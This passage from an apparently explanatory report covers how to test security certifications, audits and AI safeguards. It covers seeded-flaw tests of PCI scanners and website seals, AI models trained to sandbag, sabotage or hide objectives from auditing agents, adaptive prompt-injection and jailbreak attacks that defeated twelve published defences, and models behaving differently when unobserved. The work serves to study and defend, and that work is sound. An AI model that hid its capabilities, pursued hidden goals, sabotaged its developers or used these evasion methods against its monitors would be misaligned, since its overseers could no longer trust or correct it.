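A pass shows that this auditor's strategy did not settle on a failure mode. By the paper's main theorem, it shows that the system is robust across all subgroups only when the strategy is certain to find a failure mode eventually if one exists. Even then, passing is equivalent to robustness only in the limit, as the budget *m* grows without bound.

In the experiments, weak auditors with fixed plans often passed the systems that were bad at chemistry. The statistics were correct, because the systems had passed those audits, but a buyer who took the result as proof of robustness would have been wrong. Zhou and colleagues recommend combining expert knowledge, which finds likely failures quickly, with an automated search that eventually finds the rest.

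The theorem also concerns subgroups of a fixed distribution of inputs, which makes it hard to apply to attacks. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 emails a month, so a subgroup must contain at least 500 of them to count. A fraudster sends 50 emails, and all of them work. If the assistant handles everything else correctly, even the worst subgroup of 500 contains 450 correct responses, which is 90% and meets the threshold, so the model's null is true.

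An auditor can get closer to the question by changing the distribution of test cases. Each test case could be a complete campaign against one order, drawn at random from the campaigns that a named group of testers or a named attack program would run. The audit would then look for kinds of campaign that succeed too often. Zhou and colleagues discuss a similar case, where the auditor must generate test inputs because no real ones exist yet. A failure found this way is real, though it may be rarer in practice than ε. A pass applies only to the inputs that the generator tends to produce, and attackers can try things it never would. The method is therefore much better for proving that a system is vulnerable than for proving it robust.

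### How many systems a comparison needs

A study that compares certified and uncertified products needs enough of them to distinguish a real difference from chance. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. For two groups with failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual target of 80% power at the 5% significance level requires roughly this many systems in each group:

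*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Suppose 2% of uncertified systems and 1% of certified ones have a security incident in a year. The formula gives a sample size of about 2,300 systems per group, with 46 incidents expected in the uncertified group and 23 in the certified group. With only 200 systems per group, the expected numbers are four and two, and chance could easily reverse the difference.

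A study that attacks the products needs far fewer of them than one that counts incidents, because attacks succeed more often than incidents occur. If testers can break 40% of uncertified products and 20% of certified ones, about 80 products per group are enough. But the study measures what the testers could do, which may differ from what criminals do.

Comparing two systems' failure rates also takes more testing than setting an upper limit on one system's rate. Kaur calculates that showing a fall in a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts for each version, again with 80% power. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the power is only about 23%, even with a more lenient one-sided test. But if a model has no failures on those 520 prompts, that is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

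The formula assumes the systems are independent. If each vendor in the study sells five products built on the same code, and their results have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8 and the required sample rises from 2,300 systems to about 4,100. Products that share an underlying language model may be more closely correlated than that, since one new jailbreak can affect them all on the same day.

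### How precise a detection rate is

Some studies test the auditors by giving them systems with seeded flaws, which the researchers put there on purpose. Suppose an auditor finds 12 of 29. The detection rate is 41%, but with so few flaws it could easily have come out higher or lower. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range for the true rate from the observed share *r* and the number of flaws *n*, with *z* = 1.96:

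[*r* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If an auditor finds 12 of 29 flaws, the range for its detection rate is roughly 26% to 59%, so it might miss anywhere from two flaws in five to nearly three in four. Narrowing the range to about ten points on either side would take around 95 flaws. Giving the same 29 flaws to five auditors does not produce 145 independent observations, because a flaw that is hard for one auditor is probably hard for the others.

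The formula also gives the margin of error for the earlier measurements. The refund assistant made 24 false refunds on 200 orders, which puts its false-refund rate between 8% and 17% and its robustness gap between 6 and 15 percentage points. If a regulator attacks 50 randomly chosen products from a large certification scheme and finds 8 weak ones, the false-pass rate could be anywhere from 8% to 29%.

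### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

In a real product, nobody knows how many flaws there are. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals, estimates the number from the overlap between the flaws two auditors find. Suppose two auditors work separately, auditor A finds 12 flaws, auditor B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists.

| | Found by B | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 6 | 6 |
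| Missed by A | 4 | Unknown |

B found half of A's 12 flaws. If B is equally good at finding the flaws A missed, B's other 4 finds are half of those. A therefore missed 8, of which 4 are still undiscovered, and the total is 20. In general, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the overlap. A smaller overlap means more undiscovered flaws. If the lists shared only 2 flaws, the estimated total would be 60.

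This simple formula is unreliable for short lists and gives no estimate when the lists don't overlap. The statistician Douglas Chapman's corrected version, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, gives 19.4 in the example. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, compared six estimators on simulated inspections of software with 30 defects, running 1,000 inspections for each of 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty. Chapman's was the best guide for deciding whether to inspect the software again.

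All of this assumes that flaws are about equally easy to find. Suppose a product has 20 easy flaws, which each auditor finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each auditor will find about 20 flaws, and about 16 will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is then about 24 flaws, when there are 40. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also conclude that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. This error is dangerous because it makes a product look more thoroughly searched than it is.

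The auditors must also work independently. If both use the same public list of attacks, they will find and miss the same flaws. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows how badly shared blind spots can distort the result. The study used several incomplete logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of them. When the estimate combined two kinds of activity log with a record of what the agent had changed, its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs left after Theodoro excluded 23 with technical faults. With the activity logs alone, which lost records in the same outages, the interval contained the true number in only 10. Simulations in the same study produced intervals that were badly wrong but hardly wider than usual, so the output did not reveal the error. This suggests choosing a second auditor who uses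 a different method, such as reading the code when the first one sent attack emails.

Someone also has to decide whether two finds are the same flaw. If A reports a trick with a Welsh email and B reports one with a French email, these could be two flaws or a single filter that only works in English. Counting one flaw as two reduces the overlap and inflates the estimate. Ecologists who identify animals by their DNA have the same problem. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that a laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many random inputs, because it is unclear which crashes have the same cause and the finds are not independent.

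The product must also stay the same between the two audits. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which a company leaves the vulnerabilities the first team found unfixed to see whether a second team finds them again. Leaving them unfixed is safer on a test copy than on a product in use.

A researcher with only one tester can estimate how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind of failure. *STADS* (2018) does this for fuzzing with the Good-Turing estimator, which divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 1,000 attack emails reveal 15 kinds of failure, 5 of which occurred only once, the chance that the next email reveals a new kind is about 0.5%. This estimate holds only while the tester keeps generating emails in the same way. An attacker using a different method has an unknown chance of finding a new kind of failure.

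## Give auditors systems with known flaws

Capture-recapture can only estimate how many flaws an audit missed, whereas a researcher who plants the flaws can count the misses. To test an auditor on the refund assistant, the researcher would:

1. Choose flaws that the auditor's own standard obliges them to look for, so that a miss is the auditor's failure and not a gap in the standard.
2. Plant the flaws, with a switch for each, and attack the assistant to confirm that each one works.
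3. Prepare a clean version with every flaw switched off, to find out how often the auditor raises a false alarm.
4. Buy the audit as an ordinary customer.
5. Record which flaws the auditor reports and whether they issue the certificate.
6. Fix only what the auditor insists on, resubmit the assistant until it passes, and count the flaws that remain.

The fifth step gives the detection rate. The sixth step is worth the extra trouble because an auditor can report a serious flaw and still issue the certificate, but the step works only if the auditor believes the customer is real.

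### A shop with 35 switchable flaws

Online shops that take card payments have to pass a remote security scan every quarter. The Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council, an alliance of card brands such as Visa and Mastercard, writes the rules and approves the scanning companies. Most shops are too small to need an on-site audit, so their whole assessment is the scan and a questionnaire they fill in themselves.

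Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scans by turning OpenCart, a free program for running online shops, into a working shop with a dummy payment system and 35 flaws that they could switch on or off. The scanners' remit covered 29 of the flaws, and the rules require a shop to fix 26 of those before it can pass. The other six concerned how the shop stores data, such as whether it keeps customers' card security codes. Remote scans can't detect these flaws, and the researchers included them to show the limits of scanning.

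They then obtained six scanning services, four of them approved by the council, through purchases and free trials. The fees totaled $1,198. Each service first scanned the shop with all its flaws switched on. The researchers then made only the repairs that the service required and ordered another scan, repeating this until the shop passed. They numbered the scanners instead of naming them.

| Scanner | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop | Of those left, flaws the scanner had found |
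|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (approved) | $2,190 a year | 21 (72%) | 7 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 (approved, same engine) | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 (59%) | 18 | 7 |
| 5 (approved) | $250 a year | 16 (55%) | 15 | 3 |
| 6 (not approved) | $59 a quarter | 16 (55%) | 20 | 7 |
| 3 (not approved) | $67 a month | 7 (24%) | 25 | 4 |

The best scanner's detection rate has a 95% range of about 54% to 85%. The table also shows why a detection rate is not enough. Scanner 5 found one fewer flaw than scanners 1 and 4, but it left three fewer flaws in the certified shop because it required more repairs.

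All six scanners certified a version of the shop that sent login details over an unencrypted connection, a flaw none of them detected. They also missed the two login forms that were open to SQL injection, which lets an attacker run database commands by typing them into a form. Scanner 2 wrongly reported an SQL injection flaw in the currency selector, so the researchers had to rewrite harmless code to get their certificate.

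The scanners sometimes detected a flaw but didn't act on it. All six detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. The rules make this an automatic failure, but four certified the shop anyway.

The paper's abstract says that none of the six scanners fully complied with the council's guidelines, while the main text says that five of the six did not. The results table suggests that both could be right if the main text counts only scanners that failed to act on flaws they detected, and the abstract also counts failures to detect flaws. Five scanners certified the shop despite detecting must-fix flaws. Scanner 5's failure was fairly mild, as it let the shop go on revealing details of its server software. Scanner 2 acted on what it found but missed seven must-fix flaws, including SQL injection, which the guidelines tell scanners to look for.

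Some flaws are evidently hard to find from outside, so missing them doesn't show that the scanning companies were lazy. Their services sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests each, and the traffic showed that they had tried to find flaws such as SQL injection. Rahaman and colleagues also ran four general-purpose website scanners on the flaws that the PCI services had missed. The two free ones found one flaw each, and the two commercial ones found none. But the difficulty of finding flaws doesn't excuse certifying a shop after the scanner has reported its open database.

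### A scan of 1,203 real shops

If scanners certify flawed test shops, many real shops should have similar flaws. To check, Rahaman and colleagues wrote a lightweight scanner that ran the 17 of the 29 tests that would not disturb a live site. They used it on 1,203 sites that take card payments, drawn from lists of popular websites. Of these, 1,031 (86%) had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them, and 520 (43%) had two or more. The scanner seems reliable. When the researchers checked its results by hand on 100 of the sites, they found one false alarm among 232 reports. They later publicly released both the test shop and the scanner.

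The researchers did not see the shops' certificates, so the 86% is not a confirmed false-pass rate. They assumed that most of the shops had passed a scan, because banks require one from merchants, but the banks may not always have checked.

The figure also depends heavily on what counts as disqualifying. The most common disqualifying flaw, found on 63% of the sites, was loading a script from another company without checking it for tampering. Attackers can steal card data this way, but they first have to corrupt the other company's script. Flaws that attackers could exploit more directly were rarer. About 14% of the sites did not switch visitors to an encrypted connection, 9% ran an outdated remote-access program with known weaknesses, and none had a database with the default password. The share of shops that a criminal could have broken into that day was therefore probably well below 86%.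 But the light scanner could not test for SQL injection, so it may have given some badly flawed shops a clean result.

### Three tests of website seals

A website seal is an image that a security company lets a client display after scanning the client's site. In 2014, seals cost between $84 and $2,388 a year, and sellers advertised them largely by promising higher sales. In *Clubbing Seals*, Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues (2014) found 8,302 sites with seals from ten providers and tested in three ways whether a seal indicated that a site was secure.

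The researchers first built an online shop with 12 flaws and got seals or free trials from eight of the providers. The other two providers checked whether the shop was a real business, and the researchers did not try to get around that check. The best provider found 5 of the 11 flaws that applied to its service (45.5%). Five others found between 25% and 33%, and two found none. Those two had only listed the server's open ports and looked for certain files, which cannot reveal flaws in a web application.

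The researchers chose flaws they had met on real websites, and no common standard obliged the providers to find them. Four of the flaws were missed by all eight providers and by three widely used commercial scanners, so these may have been unfair. But half of the providers also missed a textbook case of SQL injection, which all of them should have caught. The three scanners found 5, 5 and 6 of the 11 flaws, at least as many as the best seal provider.

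For the second test, the researchers asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. A tester spent at most eight hours on each and found severe flaws in seven, including six with flaws that were easy to find. In three of the four shops among them, the tester could order goods or services at any price. At one shop outside this group, the apostrophe in the word "don't" in the researchers' request triggered a database error, which revealed a flaw before anyone had attacked the site.

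Seven out of nine is a high rate, but the 95% range runs from about 45% to 94%, and the owners who accepted may differ from the 991 who refused or didn't reply. They might be more careful than average, or might already suspect a problem. The result does show that a system with a seal can still have flaws that a competent attacker can find in a working day.

The third test compared sites with and without seals. For each of 2,238 sites with a seal, the researchers found one without that was in the same category and within ten places in a popularity ranking. They then looked for nine signs of good or bad security practice that are visible from outside. Three differed significantly:

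- 42.3% of sites with seals and 30.0% of those without protected their cookies (small files that keep a visitor logged in) from theft by malicious scripts.
- 6.4% of sites with seals and 11.9% of those without used hidden codes to stop other sites from submitting forms in a visitor's name.
- 3.7% of sites with seals and 5.1% of those without stopped other sites from displaying their pages inside a frame, a trick that can make visitors click on something they can't see.

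The first favours the sites with seals and the other two favour those without. A fourth measure, restricting cookies to encrypted connections, was more common on sites with seals, at 1.83% against 0.42%, and the paper reports this difference as just short of significant. But if both percentages covered all 2,238 sites in each group, the difference would be clearly significant, so the paper may have used fewer sites for this comparison. Either way, the sites with seals did not show consistently better practice. The signs are only rough indicators, though, because a site can have all of them and still be open to SQL injection.

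Van Goethem and colleagues also found that seals can help attackers. Most providers hide the seal if a client doesn't fix a flaw within a few days, so anyone who watches for disappearing seals can find sites that are probably vulnerable. Over two months, the seals on 333 sites vanished or reappeared.

### Fake products sent to official certifiers

The closest precedent for testing a notified body comes from medicine. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), undercover reporters invented a metal hip implant based on one that its maker had recalled worldwide, and presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries. Their file stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body, so a reviewer could find the flaw just by reading it.

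The design passed as acceptable for use in patients, but the reporters did not fully test all 14 certifiers. They mainly asked for quotations, and the approvals in Slovakia and the Czech Republic were provisional, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that SGS, one of the companies, said its technical review would have caught the problem. The reporters could have tested that claim only by paying for the full procedure. At the quoted prices of €2,750 to €50,000 per certificate, taking all 14 bodies to a final decision would have cost between €38,500 and €700,000.

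The investigation had consequences even without a detection rate. The British health secretary promised to close the loophole, and the number of notified bodies under the old device rules fell from 75 to 58 over several years. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* attributes this drop to the extra scrutiny.

Governments can run such tests themselves. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested Energy Star, the federal label for energy-efficient products. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phony products get U.S. energy-efficiency label*, they submitted 20 fake products, and the programme certified 15, rejected two and did not respond about the other three. One successful application was for a "room air cleaner" whose picture showed an electric heater with a feather duster and strips of fly paper attached. GAO's *Energy Star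 Program* (2010) concluded that the certification was vulnerable to fraud. The test measured whether anyone read the applications, because the products were invented rather than working ones with a hidden defect.

### AI models with planted behaviours

No published study appears to have tested commercial AI auditors, or notified bodies that assess AI systems, in this way. AI researchers have instead tested their own teams and tools by training models to have a hidden flaw and asking someone else to find it. These flaws are mostly in the model's conduct, such as flattery or deliberate underperformance, and are not openings for an outside attacker. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of whether auditors would find weaknesses like those in the refund assistant.

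Anthropic researchers ran an exercise in 2025 in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports this result and notes that a team can't repeat such an exercise once it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving the challenge to an AI agent, which also uncovered a hidden goal.

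Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea to 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, including inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in four copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Two copies learned it from invented documents that described it, and two from sample conversations that showed it. They then trained both copies in each pair not to confess, one more strongly than the other.

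The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran this audit 16 times for each combination of model and tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied passages for the audited model to continue.

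How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On this second group, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points over ordinary conversation.

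Detection also varied by behaviour, and more evidence sometimes made it worse. Using ordinary conversation, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 17. When it could also read summaries of another auditing program's conversations with the models, it identified the habit of agreeing in 41 runs, but the concern for animal welfare in only 37. The agent had relied too much on the summaries and asked fewer questions of its own.

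These detection rates don't include a penalty for false alarms. The agent had ten guesses, and every model had a flaw to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how much false alarms matter. Sandbagging means that a model hides what it can do, which could make a dangerous model look safe in an evaluation. In the study, run at the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations, one team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers prove that the hidden ability existed. The other three were benign but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might mislead the auditors.

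A second team of three or four people had a total of 160 hours of work to tell the sandbagging models from the benign ones. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three benign models, so they judged one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they found the sandbagger they had missed. That raised their score to two in five, the same as if they had flagged all five models without examining them.

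The team that built these models was trying hard to win, and Taylor and colleagues caution that one team of auditors and so few models are not enough to establish a general detection rate. Auditing worked much better in an easier test by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026). In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, they tested the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before release. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two benign ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the result doesn't show how the same audit would do against the models in the sandbagging game.

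These studies give mixed evidence on whether access to a model's internals helps auditors. In the 56-model test, tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that only sent text. On models with the stronger training against confession, they also did worse on average than plain conversation. In the sandbagging game, however, the auditors found the second sandbagger only after they could retrain the models, which a black-box auditor cannot do. Greater access seems to help when the auditor knows how to use it. The 56-model test also used a small model as its auditor, and a stronger one might get more out of the same tools.

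### What can distort the result

Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrow training may leave traces that make a model easier to audit. Taylor and colleagues suspect that their sandbagging models, which were trained directly to underperform, may be harder to catch than models that learned to do so by accident. The detection rate fell from 51.3% to 22.2% when only the planting method changed, so a test should use several methods and report the results for each separately.

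Researchers can also use flaws that arose naturally. The 2014 shop ran an outdated version of a popular shop program with a known weakness, and the fake hip copied a real failure. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) studies AI agents that try to improve scientific machine-learning models. The researchers gave AI auditors from three companies' model families five records of agents that had gamed their evaluation during a pilot, and report that all three reliably detected the obvious cheating. The drawback is that known cases are usually ones that somebody has already noticed, so the set would not include subtler cheating.

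An AI auditor's results also depend on the materials it receives. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) varied these materials for an automated auditor of coding agents, for example by adding a real codebase or records of the agent's earlier behaviour, and concluded that they can affect what the auditor draws out. A detection rate therefore applies to a particular auditor with particular materials, and a company that buys the same auditor but gives it less material may get a weaker audit.

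Auditors may recognise a test. The PCI council already tests scanning companies on its own site with seeded flaws, and approves only those that pass. The four approved scanners had therefore all passed such a test, yet each missed between 8 and 13 of the 29 flaws in the researchers' shop. The council told Rahaman and colleagues that it keeps changing its test sites to stop scanners from gaming them. Gaming or differences between the two sets of flaws may explain some of the misses.

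Unlike an automated scan, a human auditor can become suspicious of a customer, so an invented company would need staff and records to get through an audit of its AI management system. It might be more practical for a real company to plant flaws in a copy of its own product shortly before an audit. The auditor would see a genuine customer, but the company would have to accept the risk of failing and make sure that nobody deployed the flawed copy.

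Contracts and law limit what researchers can do and publish. Some scanning companies forbid their customers to publish test results, which is why the 2019 study gives numbers instead of names. A shop owner can learn from it that some scanners are much worse than others, but not which to avoid. Applying for a certificate with false documents may also count as deception, even for research. Government investigators such as those at the GAO are better placed to run this kind of test, and a regulator could require auditors to consent to it as a condition of approval.

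A test also has to protect bystanders. Rahaman and colleagues put their shop online shortly before each scan, took it down right afterwards, and blocked requests from everyone except the scanners. A flawed refund assistant would need similar isolation, with invented customers and no real money.

Researchers should exclude flaws outside the auditor's remit from the detection rate. Counting the six storage flaws, which no remote scanner could have found, would lower scanner 2's rate from 72% to 60%. These flaws still matter to customers, who may assume that a certified shop stores their card details safely, so researchers can report them separately as a measure of what the scheme leaves unchecked. In the longest PCI questionnaire, 271 of the 340 questions concern company policies and features that no outside scan can verify, so the scheme depends on merchants to answer them honestly.

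Finally, the researchers in these purchases behaved like honest customers, who want the auditor to see everything. A dishonest customer can show the auditor a different product. Van Goethem and colleagues tested this on the seal providers by sending the scanners' traffic to a harmless static page, while ordinary visitors would still have reached the flawed shop. The change took two extra lines in the server's settings and worked on every provider they tested.

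## Attack systems that have passed

Planted flaws test the auditor, so a researcher who wants to know how well a certified product withstands attack has to attack the product itself. For the refund assistant, the researcher would give the version that passed to testers who had no part in the audit, then compare the share of orders on which they get a false refund with the rate in the certificate.

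Nobody appears to have published this experiment for an AI system that an audit firm certified. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who attacked defences after the developers had reported low attack success rates. They were therefore testing developers' claims rather than certificates. The closest thing to a test of certified AI is a series of US government trials of face-recognition products.

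### How to run the attack

The researcher would:

1. Obtain the exact version that the certificate names, including its instructions, filters and tools.
2. Write down the claimed rate, the certified threat model and a series of budgets before the first attack.
3. Recruit independent attackers and tell them everything that the threat model lets an attacker know.
4. Let them attack each order up to the largest budget, and record the try on which the assistant first fails.
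5. Plot the share of orders that have failed by each budget, with the claimed rate as a horizontal line.
6. Repeat the test with an attacker the certificate did not allow for, such as one who can attach photographs, and plot the result as a separate curve.

Recording the first failure gives the whole curve from one set of orders. The curve can look very different at its two ends. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, working as a coding agent. An adaptive attack program wrote the attacks, which were prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the agent reads). The last column shows what the formula for independent tries predicts from the first result.

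| Tries | Measured success | Prediction if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

A certificate of "at most 5%" with no stated attempt budget would look accurate after one attempt but be 58 points too low after a hundred. The measured curve also flattens well below the prediction, presumably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Nobody could have calculated the 63% from the 4.7%, so the researcher has to test the larger budgets.

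Budgets are harder to count when the attackers are people. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a safeguard against jailbreaks, researchers gave testers eight harmful questions and asked for one method that would get detailed answers to all of them. The testers reported how long each method took to develop. When the researchers totalled the queries, they left out anyone who had 5% or less of their queries refused by the safeguard, because those people may not have been attacking. Without a rule like this, ordinary use can inflate the number of attacks a system appears to have survived.

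The testers' emails should look like the shop's ordinary mail, because models may behave differently when they think nobody is monitoring them. Ulurmak and Kurban review experiments on whether they do.

Researchers should publish the test design, the attack budgets and the success rates, but send working attacks only to the provider. Some of the studies below print examples of successful attacks, on the grounds that secrecy would leave people with a false sense of security. That argument is weaker for a certified product in daily use, because a published attack could be used against its customers until the provider fixed the flaw.

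### Repeating the attack after an update

A second test some months later can mislead, because both the product and the attackers will have changed. The researcher can separate the two by keeping the old version and the old attacks. Suppose the shop replaced the assistant's language model in June, and testers ran all four combinations in November:

| | Attacks known in March | Attacks known in November |
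|---|---|---|
| Certified version (March) | 12% | 18% |
| Current version | 9% | 21% |

A provider that reruns its saved attacks will report that their success rate fell from 12% to 9%. An outsider who attacks the current product will find a rate of 21% and may blame the auditor for all of it, although the auditor could have found only 12 of those points in March. New attacks added 6 points, and the update added 3 more against an attacker who uses those new attacks.

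Attackers improve quickly. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested attack programs built on a range of Google models up to Gemini 4 Argon, and found that the strength of the attacking model mattered. An existing attack program broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the researchers' own broke 6 with a budget of 25 queries. These numbers are small, but they show how testing with a weak attacker can make a product look safer than it is. The attack program also did better when it could save successful strategies for later scenarios. Saving strategies is realistic, but it makes later results depend on earlier ones, so a researcher comparing versions should restart the program with no saved strategies for each one.

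The full comparison requires a copy of the certified version from March. If the product runs on the provider's servers and the provider has deleted that version, the researcher can still measure today's failure rate but cannot tell how much of it the auditor missed.

### Twelve defences with published claims

The largest set of re-attacks, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), covered 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed list of old attacks or a general attack program that ignored the defence.

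The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used a loop that proposes attacks, scores the results and revises the best attacks. One version trained a language model to write better attacks, another generated variations of promising ones, and a third used gradients. The team also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

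| Defence | Idea | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Mark trusted text with special symbols | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Add a prompt tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Train the model against known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Train the model against known injections | Every case tested |
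| MetaSecAlign | Train an agent's model against known injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Flag suspicious text with a separate classifier | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Same | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Check whether the text disrupts a secret dummy task | Over 80% |
| MELON | Rerun the agent with a dummy request and compare its actions | 95% |

MetaSecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of agent tasks, so its robustness gap is 94 points. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as with no defence.

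MELON also shows how much the threat model can matter. The defence relies on the attacker not knowing about its dummy request. An attacker without that knowledge succeeded 76% of the time, and one who had read the paper and code succeeded 95% of the time. Under MELON's own assumptions, only the 76% counts against it, because the higher rate came from an attacker who knew about the dummy request.

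The results are less useful for predicting what an ordinary criminal would achieve. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, so they allowed a great deal of computing and did not plot success against budget. When attacking filters, their program had access to each filter's confidence score, which a customer writing to a shop would not have. On a selected set of scenarios, the program succeeded in 69% and the contestants collectively in 100%, with a scenario counted as broken if any contestant broke it. The benchmarks also differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71% does not make it the best of the twelve.

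But the overall finding is hard to dismiss, because the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, since automatic judges can be fooled, and another group has since repeated part of the work. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers seven of the same defences, and those with the best results on fixed attacks still failed up to 50.0% of the time against adaptive ones. The difference from the earlier rates may come from the attackers, the models or the sample. The adaptive tests used cases chosen for being vulnerable, and there were only 40, so a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

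### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

A test that takes less work keeps the prompts fixed but uses ones the developer has never seen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) ran 1,445 prompts through ten guardrail models, classifiers that decide whether a request is safe to pass on. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy but scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

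These accuracies mix harmful prompts, which the guardrail should block, with harmless ones, which it should allow. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that allowed everything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a 31-point drop caused only by the different mix of prompts. Young also gives each model's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, which is enough to estimate how many harmful prompts each model caught in each set. The ranges reflect uncertainty about the 10 harmless new prompts.

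| Guardrail | Public, all | New, all | Public, harmful only | New, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The collapses in Qwen3Guard's and WildGuard's performance are real. LlamaGuard's reported loss of 26 points almost disappears, because it was about equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both sets. A small loss doesn't mean a model works well, either. Granite-Guardian missed about half of the harmful prompts from either set and wrongly blocked a third of the harmless ones.

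The reason for the 57-point drop is less clear. Young puts the margin of error on the new set at 8.2 points, far too small to explain it. Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts in training, or the new ones may be harder. Young wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, often as business or research questions. In one printed example, a supposed vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, which a reasonable guardrail might allow. Nobody revised the prompts after seeing a refusal, so an adaptive attacker could succeed more often than these prompts did.

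### Defences that held up

In tests published in 2026, several defences did much better against adaptive attacks. Most of them limit what the language model can do after an attack succeeds, instead of relying on the model to recognise the attack.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks every action an agent tries to take and blocks those that its policy forbids. Its weakness is that a language model writes the policy and updates it as the agent works. They designed an attack to make that model treat the harmful action as routine. They ran the experiment three times with a small open-weight model as the agent, on part of AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks with instructions hidden in the emails and files.

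| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
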